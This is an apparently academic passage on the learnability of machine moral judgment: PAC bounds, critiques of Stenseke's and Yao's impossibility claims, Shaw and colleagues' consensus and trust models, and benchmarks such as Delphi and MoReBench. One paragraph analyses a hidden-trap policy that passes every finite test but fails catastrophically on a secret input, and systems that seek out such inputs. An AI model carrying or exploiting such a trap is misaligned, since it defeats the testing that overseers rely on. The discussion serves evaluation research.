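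In every case, Jack or Jill either kills someone or allows someone to die, and most descriptions add motives, consequences or both. Guarini labelled "Jill kills Jack to make money" impermissible. He labelled a killing permissible if Jill acts to defend herself and the innocent, and saves many innocent lives. The network takes in one phrase at a time through eight input units. Its 24 hidden units combine each phrase with their own previous state, stored in 24 context units, so the beginning of the description still has an effect when the last phrase arrives. A single output unit then gives 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible.

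The values of the hidden units place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini plotted 326 training and test cases this way. Zero separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones along the direction in which the cases varied most.

Guarini paid special attention to a case based on Judith Thomson's 1971 thought experiment about abortion, in which kidnappers connect you to a famous violinist who will die if you walk away. Some people think that walking away is permissible because it only allows the violinist to die, but that abortion after rape is impermissible because it kills. Guarini trained his network to follow this division. He then tested it on a case in which Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, sparing herself nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified the killing as impermissible, as he had trained it to. But when he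 measured the distance from this case to the groups of permissible and impermissible cases, allowing for how spread out each group was, it lay closer to the permissible group.

Guarini explains that features such as escaping a burden had appeared in many permissible cases, so they still pulled this case towards that group, although the killing outweighed them in the final verdict. He describes the learned space in terms of contributory standards, under which a feature counts for or against permissibility but other features may outweigh it. Dancy rejects even general standards of this kind. Guarini had raised similar doubts in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, where he gave a central role to "surveyable" standards, those of limited length and complexity. The PAC theorem has no such restriction and applies even to a function too long for anyone to read, provided that the class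 is small enough for the sample.

The experiment is weak evidence about shapelessness. Guarini chose the vocabulary and assigned some labels by the form of the description. He labelled "allows to die" permissible when the result was freedom from a burden, but labelled "kills" impermissible when the result was the same. That part of the target had a descriptive shape before training, so learning it cannot show whether the correct moral verdicts have one. The result also comes without a guarantee. A standard network of this size has about 800 adjustable weights. If each weight takes sixteen bits, the bound for a finite class gives a guarantee at ε = 0.01 only with roughly 900,000 cases, and Guarini had 326. His network does show how a system can learn a verdict without being given a rule, and how that verdict can fit badly with others it has learned.

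### Whether the proof presupposes its answer

Even if a learnable pattern exists, Stenseke doubts that a machine would gain new moral insight by learning it, because training requires a performance measure, such as a score or an objective function. The makers must choose this measure before training, and it determines which behaviour counts as better. He compares moral machine learning in this respect to divine command theory, which equates the right act with whatever God commands. He thinks the answer to the moral question is present from the start in both. He also cites Karl Popper's observation that the architects of an induction machine must decide in advance which things count as similar, and so have interpreted the world for the machine.

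In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes a more ambitious version of the charge, called the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning where they cannot write out all the rules. Yao argues that teaching a rule safely requires examples that define its boundaries in every context, and that producing those examples requires complete knowledge of the rule. He concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

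Both arguments leave out the difference between judging one case and having a theory of all cases. A person can tell whether a papaya is tasty by eating it, without knowing how colour and softness predict taste. Measuring a PAC learner's performance requires only this kind of judgment. Someone supplies the correct action for each sampled context, and the learner counts its disagreements. If triage depends on at most three of thirty features, a senior doctor has to judge 2,010 patients, and the guarantee then covers an assistant that can face more than a billion different contexts. A random sample can replace a complete list when the tolerated error, ε, is above zero. Yao's premise that the examples must be comprehensive would be correct if ε were zero, because any context outside the sample might then be an exception.

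Part of Stenseke's objection still holds despite this reply. Counting disagreements treats all mistakes as equally bad. A designer who gives some mistakes more weight makes another moral judgment, and so does a designer who decides which features to record. Case judgments are also least available where people most want help. If the doctors cannot agree whether to override a confused patient's refusal, their judgments do not define a measure of error for such patients.

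His doubt about new moral insight seems too strong, though. A function learned from 2,010 judgments gives verdicts on patients nobody has considered, and some of those verdicts may surprise the people who supplied the labels. Guarini's abortion case suggests that people may also reconsider a verdict they had accepted if the case turns out to be more like ones they judged the other way. They would still have to decide whether the old verdict or the apparent similarity is mistaken, but the similarity would be one they had not noticed.

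### Stenseke's impossibility conclusion

Stenseke bases his conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible on a survey of results about computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Many of these results concern an agent that works out the best action from first principles. Suppose it can combine any of n actions into a plan, and the value of a plan isn't just the sum of the values of its parts. To be certain of finding the best plan, the agent has to check about 2ⁿ combinations. At a billion combinations per second, this takes 13 days for 50 actions and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for choosing among 60 salad-bar ingredients, but that is the time at one combination per second.) Other problems are undecidable, which means no algorithm solves every instance. One of them is planning without a time limit when the agent can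 observe only part of its situation.

The conclusion depends on requiring the agent to find the best action and to do so in every instance. Relaxing only the first requirement may not help, since Stenseke points out that even approximate solutions are often intractable. The tolerance ε relaxes the second by allowing the agent to fail completely in a small share of contexts. A worst-case result does not show what share of an emergency department's patients present the hard instances.

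A learned function also avoids much of the computation. Stenseke himself observes that an agent can reuse a solution almost instantly when a problem recurs. But the people who supply the labels can't search through 2⁶⁰ plans either, so the agent will learn whatever shortcuts they take.

Stenseke's argument about learning relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, but he grants that using the theorem against moral learning systems that aim for less than perfect universality may be unfair. He advises aiming for the best possible result with limited resources. That advice is compatible with everything a PAC theorem guarantees, so his conclusion depends on requiring perfection.

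### The theorems of "The Alignment Trap"

Yao's preprint is about AI safety, but its results would carry over to moral action because a safe policy is a function from inputs to outputs that avoids harm. He assumes that a capable system can implement any yes-or-no function on a set of m inputs, where m grows with capability. He also assumes that a system counts as safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any possible input. As systems become more powerful, society tolerates less risk, so the required error approaches zero.

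Yao's main result about checking concerns a policy that takes m yes-or-no inputs. He takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The policy is therefore perfectly safe only if the formula is true under every assignment. Nobody knows a fast method of deciding this for all formulas, and most computer scientists believe there is none. If the formula is false under any assignment, the policy errs on at least one of its 2ᵐ inputs, so the proof still works when the tolerated error ε is smaller than 2⁻ᵐ.

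This condition is very restrictive. The threshold 2⁻ᵐ shrinks as m grows, so at a fixed tolerance the proof covers only the simpler systems, for which a computer can check every input. This contradicts Yao's claim that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The last column below shows how many random tests are needed for a policy with an error above ε to have less than a 1% chance of passing them all.

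| Tolerated error ε | Largest m the proof covers | Number of possible inputs at that m | Random tests that suffice at any m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 64 | 459 |
| 1 in a million | 19 | 524,288 | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 29 | about 537 million | about 4.6 billion |

Random tests cannot show whether an error rate is just above or just below the tolerance, and deciding this exactly can remain hard. But random tests are enough if the designer is content with a policy whose error rate is well below the tolerance. Yao himself treats tolerances above 1% as verifiable.

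Yao also claims to prove that safe policies have measure zero among the possible settings of a neural network's weights, meaning that a randomly chosen setting has no chance of being safe. In the proof, he defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the weights, then wrongly claims that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network below the required margin. That is true only of networks exactly at the required margin. If a network exceeds it, all networks with sufficiently similar weights are safe too, and together they have positive measure. This is consistent with his own simulation, in which 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%.

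Yao adds an "inheritance" theorem to extend such results from perfect safety to any positive tolerance. Its proof treats the policies that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when in fact the strict set is a subset of the loose one. The difference matters even when policies are points on a number line and a policy's error is its distance from zero. Only a single point has no error, and a point has no length, but the policies with an error of at most 0.01 fill an interval of length 0.02.

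In other arguments, the obstacle is the number of possible functions. Yao calculates that if exactly one function is safe, it is one of 2 raised to the power 2ᵐ yes-or-no functions of m features, or about one in 10³⁰⁸ for m = 10. This would be a serious obstacle for a designer who picked functions at random. But a learner eliminates candidates, and the number of cases it needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class of functions it considers, so restricting that class makes the problem tractable again.

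Yao's argument about rare disasters still holds if a small error rate is tolerated. To observe an event that happens once in a million cases, a learner needs on the order of a million independent cases, and about three million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A designer can write such a case by hand, but it then lies outside the random sample on which the guarantee depends. Even checking that a finished system errs no more than once in a billion cases takes billions of judged cases. Whether a system needs an error rate that low depends on the application. At that rate, Yao's example of a system that makes a thousand decisions a second would still fail every 11.6 days on average, while an emergency department with 200 patients a day would average one error every 13,700 years or so.

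Yao's other surviving point is about who or what selects the inputs. He shows that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all but causes a catastrophe on an untested input. He tries to strengthen this with a cryptographic trap that no efficient checker could find, but his trap goes off on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it 1,023 times out of 1,024. A better-hidden trap, set off by a single secret input, would escape random testing, but its average error would also be negligible. Yao argues that highly capable systems search for such exceptional inputs in pursuit of their goals, so their average performance offers little protection. This is a good reason to want worst-case guarantees for a system that can steer itself into new situations, but a much weaker one for an assistant that chooses among three actions for whichever patient arrives next.

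## The case for testing and social agreement in place of proof

Hospitals let doctors make triage decisions without proof that the decisions will be right. They rely on the doctors' training, examinations and record, and on colleagues who notice mistakes. Shaw and colleagues want to judge machines in a similar way, by whether agents come to agree on a moral function and whether its rules are consistent. A more demanding version of this view requires testing the finished agent on cases it has never seen.

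### The standard set for people

People are the only autonomous moral agents we know, so Shaw and colleagues hold that a machine should not have to meet any standard that people may fail to meet. They therefore require neither proof that a machine will never do wrong nor good behavior before it has had time to learn its society's values. They also accept that some machines may never behave ideally, provided that the population of machines largely abides by society's moral laws.

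The argument is persuasive against demanding perfection. Emergency departments stay open even though their doctors sometimes make mistakes, so it would be odd to require ε = 0 of the assistant alone. But the comparison only suggests a tolerance. If the doctors choose the wrong action for 3% of patients, someone still has to show that the assistant does so for no more than 3%.

The same error rate can also have different consequences. Two doctors usually make mistakes with different patients, so one can catch the other's mistake, whereas a thousand copies of the same assistant all make mistakes with the same kind of patient. It is also doubtful that an assistant should be allowed a learning period, because junior doctors learn under supervision and an unsupervised assistant could harm patients as it learned.

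Another objection to using human judgment as the standard draws on *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026), which argues that any agent with limited resources must trade off how many beings it considers against how thoroughly it works out the effects on them. The paper concludes that the moral alignment of machines depends on how their capacity for moral reasoning grows and where they apply it, rather than on direct imitation of human judgments. If this is right, human judges would mark a machine wrong whenever it reached a different answer because it considered more people than they did.

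### Four qualities of a moral agent

Shaw and colleagues add four requirements that do not depend on any particular ethical theory. A machine must be able to adopt the morals of any society it enters and change them if it moves to another (robustness). Its principles must not contradict one another (consistency), and they must apply to every member of the society (universality). It should also use as few firm principles as possible (simplicity), because a long list of consistent and universal rules could still be arbitrary and too restrictive.

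These requirements exclude some bad agents but admit others. Suppose the triage assistant learns from the staff to treat endangered patients only if they have insurance, and would drop this rule in a hospital with different habits. The rule does not contradict itself, it applies to everyone who arrives, and it is simpler than the correct rule. Robustness also adds a risk, because an assistant that can adopt any society's morals can adopt those of an unjust one.

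### Agreement among agents

A single agent that keeps learning may drift towards whichever group it currently serves. Engineers usually prevent such drift by gradually slowing the agent's learning, but then it could not adapt to a new society. Shaw and colleagues propose a network of agents that learn in different parts of society and adjust to one another. They borrow an equation from research on coordinating groups of machines:

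dxᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ).

Here xᵢ is agent i's current position, the sum runs over the agents it is in contact with, and αᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j. Each agent moves towards a weighted average of its contacts' positions.

Suppose x measures how much a triage assistant respects a patient's refusal, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always decisive). One assistant starts at 0 and another at 1, and each gives the other a weight of 1.

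1. The equation gives dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁ and dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂.
2. These rates add up to zero, so x₁ + x₂ stays at its starting value of 1.
3. The gap x₂ − x₁ shrinks at twice its own size per unit of time, so it equals e^(−2t).
4. Therefore x₁ = (1 − e^(−2t))/2 and x₂ = (1 + e^(−2t))/2.

After one unit of time the assistants are at 0.43 and 0.57, and after three units both are within 0.002 of 0.5. They approach 0.5 whether or not 0.5 is right. If a refusal should always be decisive, the second assistant started at the correct position and moved away from it. If the first assistant instead gives the second a weight of 3 and receives a weight of 1, they converge to 0.75. Nothing in the equation represents the correct position, so a proof of convergence establishes stability but not correctness.

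Shaw and colleagues expect the agents to settle within the range of human morals because the agents first learn from human data. Averaging keeps the result between the starting positions, but a compromise between two acceptable rules may be unacceptable. For example, averaging the rules of countries that drive on the left and countries that drive on the right would put cars in the middle of the road.

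Many moral choices can't be averaged, since nothing lies halfway between "treat now" and "wait". For these, Shaw and colleagues suggest that each agent broadcast its actions for the others to use as training cases. They claim that any agents able to learn from one another will reach consensus within a cluster, but the theorem they cite covers only the averaging equation. For example, if two assistants start with different actions and each simultaneously adopts the other's latest one, they will swap forever without agreeing. Shaw and colleagues leave building such a system and verifying that it converges to future work.

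Agreement is better evidence of correctness when people reach it independently. These agents agree because they copy one another, so a thousand of them may add little to the evidence from the first few.

### Trust between agents

Full agreement may be undesirable if a society contains groups with incompatible principles. Shaw and colleagues therefore let each agent adjust its weights according to how far it trusts the others. An observer uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that another agent is acting morally (M), given that it took action a:

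P(M | a) = P(a | M)P(M) / [P(a | M)P(M) + P(a | not M)P(not M)].

The observer judges what is moral by its own current principles. Suppose it has learned that uninsured patients should wait, and it sees a new assistant treat one immediately. It starts with 50% trust in the assistant and assumes that a moral agent would do this 10% of the time and an immoral one 70% of the time. Its trust falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35), or 12.5%. A second such action reduces it to 2%. If the observer weights agents by trust, the new assistant soon has almost no influence, even though it was right both times.

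If the assistants at 0 and 1 distrusted each other completely, both weights would be zero and neither would move. Shaw and colleagues cite simulations in which agents with Bayesian trust formed either agreeing clusters or polarised ones. Separate clusters are a sensible way to serve communities whose views differ but are all acceptable. But the trust estimate measures resemblance to the observer, so it can't be used to distinguish these communities from mistaken ones.

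### Checking rules for contradictions

The last proposal is for the agent to check its own rules. Shaw and colleagues would label the inputs of a neural network as basic statements, such as "the patient is in danger", and assign each later unit the logical sentence that fits it best. A program would then check whether all the sentences in a group could be true together. If not, the agent would have to change or discard a principle. They accept that checking every sentence after every update would take too much computation, and they ask only that the agent re-examine its principles occasionally, as people are expected to do.

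As described, the check can miss the conflicts that matter most in ethics. Consider the rules "if a patient is in danger, treat now" and "if a patient refuses, do not treat now". Both hold for a patient who is not in danger and does not refuse, so a program searching for one consistent assignment would find that one and report no conflict. The rules clash only for a patient who is in danger and refuses. To find that conflict, the program must check whether the rules can be satisfied together in every context that could arise. Rules that pass this stricter check may still be wrong.

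*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, related check for Delphi, a language model trained to predict moral judgments of everyday situations. The hybrid system paraphrases a situation, splits it into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and marks the pairs that conflict logically. An optimisation program then chooses the verdicts that best satisfy the constraints. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's verdict is positive on the part "achieve a greater good" and negative on "mass genocide", and the system's final verdict is negative.

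The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on morally charged situations designed to cause errors, but 2.0% lower on ordinary ones. Consistency therefore helped where Delphi was weak, but researchers could learn this only by comparing the systems' answers with human judgments.

### Testing on fresh cases

A direct test doesn't require the agent to be consistent, simple or in agreement with other agents. The hospital freezes the finished assistant, draws n new patients at random and compares each chosen action with the correct one. These cases are "held out", which means that nobody used them in training. If the assistant makes no mistakes, the same reasoning as for the PAC bound limits its error. An assistant whose true error is greater than ε passes all n cases with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Setting e^(−εn) ≤ δ gives

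n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is 2.9957/0.001, which rounds up to 2,996 cases. An assistant that errs on more than one patient in a thousand has less than a 5% chance of handling that many cases without a mistake.

The formula no longer includes |H|, the number of functions the learner could have chosen, because the test concerns one function fixed in advance. A training guarantee has to cover every bad function that might happen to fit the sample. The table shows the difference at the same tolerances.

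| Type of agent | Training cases for the PAC guarantee | Test cases passed without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 20 parameters, 100 values each | 95,100 | 2,996 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2¹⁶ values each | about 11 trillion | 2,996 |

The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out this test. It limits what a learner can expect on unseen cases before anyone knows the target function, while the hospital measures the result on a sample of such cases. But the hospital has no assurance in advance that any assistant will pass. An assistant with an error rate of 0.0005, half the allowed maximum, would have only a 22% chance of making no mistakes on all 2,996 cases.

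The hospital can allow some mistakes in the test if it uses a larger sample for the same error tolerance. Suppose its doctors err on 3% of patients. If the assistant errs on 20 of 1,000 random test cases, its true error rate is at most about 2.9%, with 95% confidence. That is below the doctors' rate, which is the evidence needed under the human standard.

The test cases must be ones the designers have not already used. If the hospital tests ten finished versions on the same sample and deploys one that passes, any of the ten might have passed by luck, so the number of cases needed rises to ln(10/0.05)/0.001, or 5,299. If the designers instead correct the assistant after each failure and reuse the sample, the sample has become training data and the simple bound no longer applies.

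This conflicts with robustness. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) lists the ability to adapt to a society's evolving morality as one advantage of continuous learning. But a test result covers only the function the hospital tested. In Shaw and colleagues' design, an updated model replaces the old one after passing checks for consistency and convergence, and neither check can establish that the updated model's error is still small.

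Representative cases and correct labels remain necessary, as they are for the PAC guarantee. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) distinguish two kinds of agent. If an agent makes no moral judgments of its own, designers can evaluate its moral choices while building it, but an agent in an unpredictable or very complex setting has to make such judgments. A triage assistant with a fixed set of actions in one hospital is close to the first kind, so it is a good candidate for testing.

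### How well models match human judgments

Tests of this kind became common with ETHICS, a benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It measures how well a language model predicts judgments about justice, duty, virtue, utility and everyday morality. Jiang and colleagues included some of its cases in Norm Bank, the collection of 1.7 million judgments they used to train Delphi.

On 1,000 held-out situations, Delphi matched crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, which had not trained on Norm Bank, matched them 79.5% of the time. By the same reasoning as in the triage test, Delphi's error on new situations from the same source is probably below 9%. A version of Delphi trained on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000, reached 86.9%. This shows that a large network can need far fewer moral labels than the PAC formula requires. But Delphi started from a model with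 11 billion parameters that had learned from large amounts of other text, and 2,000 examples might not be enough without that earlier training.

Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple ones. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Its verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's when a detail changed the case, and in 74.5% of cases they also moved by the same amount. A model that only repeated memorised answers to whole sentences would not produce these results.

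The score reflects the people who supplied the judgments, mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi calls eating with the left hand "normal" in India, where many people consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues also gave Delphi 8,094 statements that people of some group have a basic right, such as the right to own property. Delphi rejected 1.3% of all the statements but about 6% of those about groups defined by socioeconomic status, and its bias was strongest against poor people.

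After the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in 2021, visitors could easily elicit racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal verdicts, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as acceptable but spending $15 billion as wasteful. These reports do not contradict the 92.8% figure, because visitors chose their questions to make the system fail.

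Hand-picked cases can't establish that an error rate is low, but they can reveal a fault that a random sample would probably miss. A developer can act on such a fault without knowing how often it will occur in use. For example, if a hospital found that its triage assistant ignored refusals written in a foreign language, it could decide not to deploy the assistant, even if few patients write such refusals.

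Language models match human judgments much less often on cases that divide people. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, asked 101 participants to respond to actions in 300 ambiguous scenarios with blame, support or neutrality. Three open language models, prompted directly, matched the most common response about 30% of the time, no better than guessing among three answers. The researchers then built a system that groups scenarios by how people judged them and learns which features, such as an armed attacker, predict the group. This system matched the most common response about 60% of the time.

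In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% of the responses supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. A system that predicts "support" is marked correct, even though two in five participants answered differently. A high score on such cases therefore shows that the system can predict opinion, but not that it can find the right action.

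### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar note in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision for which people should want better evidence first.

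How serious this is depends on what the test is for. Suppose the triage assistant recognises refusals only by a yellow form that nurses attach to the file. It will pass a test on random patients from that hospital, and the bound on its error will be correct, because the bound does not depend on how the assistant recognises refusals. It will fail once the hospital changes its paperwork, and a test on cases with the form removed could expose this in advance.

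Most benchmarks provide weaker evidence than the hospital's test, because their scenarios are not a random sample of the situations the model will face. Anyone who relies on a benchmark score has to assume that whatever produced the right answers on the benchmark will also produce them elsewhere, and whether that is true does depend on the model's reasons.

Memorisation is a more basic problem because it can make the measured error itself wrong. Suppose a model memorised the answers to 60% of a public test during training and gets 10% of the remaining questions wrong. Its measured error is 4%, but its error on new cases of the same kind is 10%. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas, guards against this by keeping half of them private.

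*MoReBench* also grades the reasoning instead of the verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about the dilemmas, such as mentioning a particular person's interests. Another language model then checked which criteria each model's recorded reasoning met. In a trial of the method, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases. The two sets of arguments had similar average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria do not seem to favour one verdict.

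On average, fourteen models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice but only 47.9% of those about explaining how conflicting considerations relate to one another. The scores showed almost no correlation with results on mathematics, coding and general reasoning tests, so ability in those fields is poor evidence of moral reasoning.

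These results are useful for diagnosis but are a poor measure of trustworthiness. Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a grading criterion, and for some models the recorded reasoning was only a generated summary. A model can also write good reasons and then act on different ones. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that recent benchmarks reach different conclusions about what models can do because they define moral competence differently.

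Another approach is to build an agent whose reasons people can inspect. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that delivers packages across a bridge. If it passes a drowning person without stopping, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot then adds a rule that a person in the water gives it a duty to rescue, and applies the rule wherever someone is in the water. It can also learn which duty takes priority when two conflict.

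A reviewer could read these rules and notice that one was missing before anyone drowned, which they couldn't do from a count of correct verdicts. Someone still has to specify which facts the robot can recognise and who should judge it. In Dargasz's prototype the judge was a program with fixed rules, so the experiments show that the robot can learn reasons from feedback when someone has already written down what the feedback should be.

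## Is the correct function in a class small enough to learn?

Testing an agent on fresh cases can show that it works, but only after it has been trained. To show in advance that training will produce a working agent, a designer needs a class of functions that contains the correct one and is small enough to learn. The finite-class bound measures size by counting functions, which is a poor measure when functions have adjustable weights. The epidemic agent's class had 10⁴⁰ members only because each of its twenty weights could take 100 values. With a million values per weight, the class would have 10¹²⁰ members and the required sample would almost triple, although the agent's choices would hardly differ. If the weights can be any real numbers, the class is infinite and the bound gives no finite sample size.

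### Shattering and the VC dimension

This problem can be solved because, as Aaronson explains, the difference between two functions matters to a learner only if they make different predictions. The VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced, measures a class by the different predictions its functions can make. A class of yes-or-no functions shatters a set of contexts if, for every way of labelling those contexts yes or no, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

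Suppose the triage assistant scores each patient for urgency and likely benefit, so that each patient is a point on a plane. It draws a straight line and labels patients on one side "treat now" and those on the other "wait". Three patients whose points are not all on one line can be labelled in 2³ = 8 ways. In two of these, all three get the same label, and in the other six, one patient's label differs from the other two. A straight line can produce all eight labellings, so the class of straight-line rules shatters the three points.

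*PAC Learning, VC Dimension, and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Calvert, 2018) gives a short argument that lines cannot produce every labeling of any four patients. Suppose one patient lies inside the triangle formed by the others, and the corners are labeled "treat now" and the inner patient "wait". Any side of a line that contains all three corners also contains the inner patient, so no line can separate them. If the four patients instead form the corners of a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the point where the diagonals cross would have to lie on both sides of the line. If three or more patients lie in a row, the triangle argument applies to a patient between two others. The class therefore has VC dimension 3, although it contains infinitely many lines.

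In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved that a class of yes-or-no functions is PAC learnable for every distribution of contexts exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Their theorem needs a mild technical condition, which holds for all the classes in this section.

An infinite VC dimension makes learning impossible. Suppose a hospital plans to collect m cases. However large m is, the class shatters some set of 2m contexts. Suppose each of these contexts is equally likely to occur. The sample covers at most half of them, and the class still contains every possible labelling of the rest. By the no-free-lunch theorem, any learner gets half of those unseen contexts wrong on average, so its average total error is at least 25%.

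The class of all functions of written descriptions of any length has infinite VC dimension, so it is not learnable in the theorem's sense. The class of all functions of thirty yes-or-no features has a VC dimension of 2³⁰, or about a billion. This is finite, so the class is learnable, but the guarantee requires on the order of a billion examples or more, which is more than a hospital could collect.

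For a class with finite VC dimension, Stenseke reports the optimal sample size, which Steve Hanneke proved in 2016. It is of order

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

"Of order" means the formula leaves out a constant factor. For the straight line with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 600 cases times that constant. This number no longer depends on the precision of the weights. Blumer and colleagues proved a larger bound, because theirs multiplied the VC dimension by a logarithm of 1/(δε).

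A designer can't always find out whether a class meets the condition. Calvert proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program that lists the members of a class, whether that class is learnable. Even a method for telling whether any computer program will eventually stop, which is itself impossible, would not solve this problem. Mathematicians have worked out the answer by hand for familiar classes such as lines and polygons, which is a good reason to choose a familiar class.

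### More than two actions

The triage assistant has three actions, so the definition of shattering needs to change. In Balas Natarajan's 1989 version, we first name two different actions for each context in a set. The class shatters the set if, for every way of choosing one of the two named actions in each context, it contains a function that makes those choices. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) notes that this dimension gives a lower bound on the number of cases a learner needs. When the number of actions is finite, a class is learnable exactly when its Natarajan dimension is finite.

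The epidemic agent meets this condition. Whether it prefers isolation to vaccination for a given disease depends on the sign of the difference between two scores, and that difference is a linear combination of its twenty weights. The signs of such combinations can shatter at most twenty points, so the Natarajan dimension is at most 20, whether each weight can take 100 values or infinitely many.

An agent that writes its own replies or plans has no fixed list of actions, and Natarajan asked whether his dimension still determines what is learnable in that case. In *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022) proved that it does not, by constructing a class with Natarajan dimension 1 that no algorithm can learn. The DS dimension, which Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz defined in 2014, does determine what is learnable. A class DS-shatters a set of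 contexts if it contains a finite collection of labellings such that, for any labelling in the collection and any context in the set, another labelling in the collection differs from it only in that context.

The two dimensions can already differ with two patients and three actions. Suppose the class allows only these six combinations:

| Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|
| treat now | treat now |
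| wait | treat now |
| wait | wait |
| call a senior doctor | wait |
| call a senior doctor | call a senior doctor |
| treat now | call a senior doctor |

If the learner knows the correct action for either patient, two actions are always still possible for the other. The class therefore DS-shatters both patients and has DS dimension 2. Its Natarajan dimension is only 1, because no two actions for A can both be paired with the same two actions for B. For example, "treat now" and "wait" for A have only one possible action for B in common.

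Brukhim and colleagues proved that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension d is finite. With n training cases, their learner has an error of roughly (d^(3/2) + log(1/δ))/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the number of possible actions is unlimited, however, a learner that returns just any function that fits the sample can fail, even if the class is learnable. Their learner therefore takes extra steps, including making a short list of possible answers before choosing one.

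### When several actions are permissible

All these results assume that each context has one correct action. On a quiet night, treating a sprained ankle now and letting the patient wait may be equally acceptable. A learner that counts every disagreement with the label as an error would count whichever option the doctor on duty didn't choose as a mistake.

A better model for such cases uses a reward function r(c, a), which equals 1 if action a is acceptable in context c and 0 if it is not. The learner only has to find one acceptable action. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees a single acceptable action per training case, much as hospital records would show. The paper assumes that the true reward function belongs to a known finite class R, but assumes nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among acceptable actions.

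That freedom is valuable because a doctor's habits can be much more complicated than the standard the doctor follows. Suppose two actions are acceptable in each of the sixteen triage contexts. Even if a doctor can have only three habits in each context (always choosing the first action, always choosing the second, or picking between them at random), there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible patterns of behaviour, and all of them conform to the same standard. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a language model on example answers, can fail in this setting because it fits the model to the demonstrator's habits.

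Their own learner takes a weighted vote among the candidate reward functions. A simple scheme of this kind, for doctors who always act acceptably, works as follows.

1. Give every function in R a weight of 1.
2. For each new patient, choose the action with the most support, which is the total weight of the functions that accept it.
3. Look at what the doctor did. Delete every function that rejects the doctor's action, and double the weight of every remaining function that rejects the assistant's choice.

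The total weight never rises. Step 3 doubles the weights of the functions that accept the doctor's action but reject the assistant's, and it deletes the functions that accept the assistant's action but reject the doctor's. The deletion removes at least as much weight as the doubling adds, since otherwise the doctor's action would have won the vote. The true reward function is never deleted, and its weight doubles each time the assistant chooses an unacceptable action. After M mistakes it weighs 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the original total of |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|.

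Suppose acceptability depends on at most three of thirty features. There are 4,060 ways to choose three features, and each choice gives eight combinations of values. Each combination of values has seven possible sets of acceptable actions, so R has at most 4,060 × 7⁸, or about 23.4 billion, members. The assistant will make at most 34 mistakes, however many patients it sees. Over 3,400 random patients, this is an average error of 1% or less. The earlier bound, for contexts with one correct action each, required 2,010 cases, but it gave a high-probability guarantee rather than an average. Allowing several acceptable actions therefore requires little extra data in this example.

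In general, Joshi and colleagues obtain an error of order log|R|/m from m cases, regardless of how many actions exist or how many are acceptable. But the class still has to be small. They point out that a reward model with N 32-bit parameters has a log|R| of up to 32N. With a billion parameters, the mistake bound above would require over three trillion cases to guarantee an average error of 1%.

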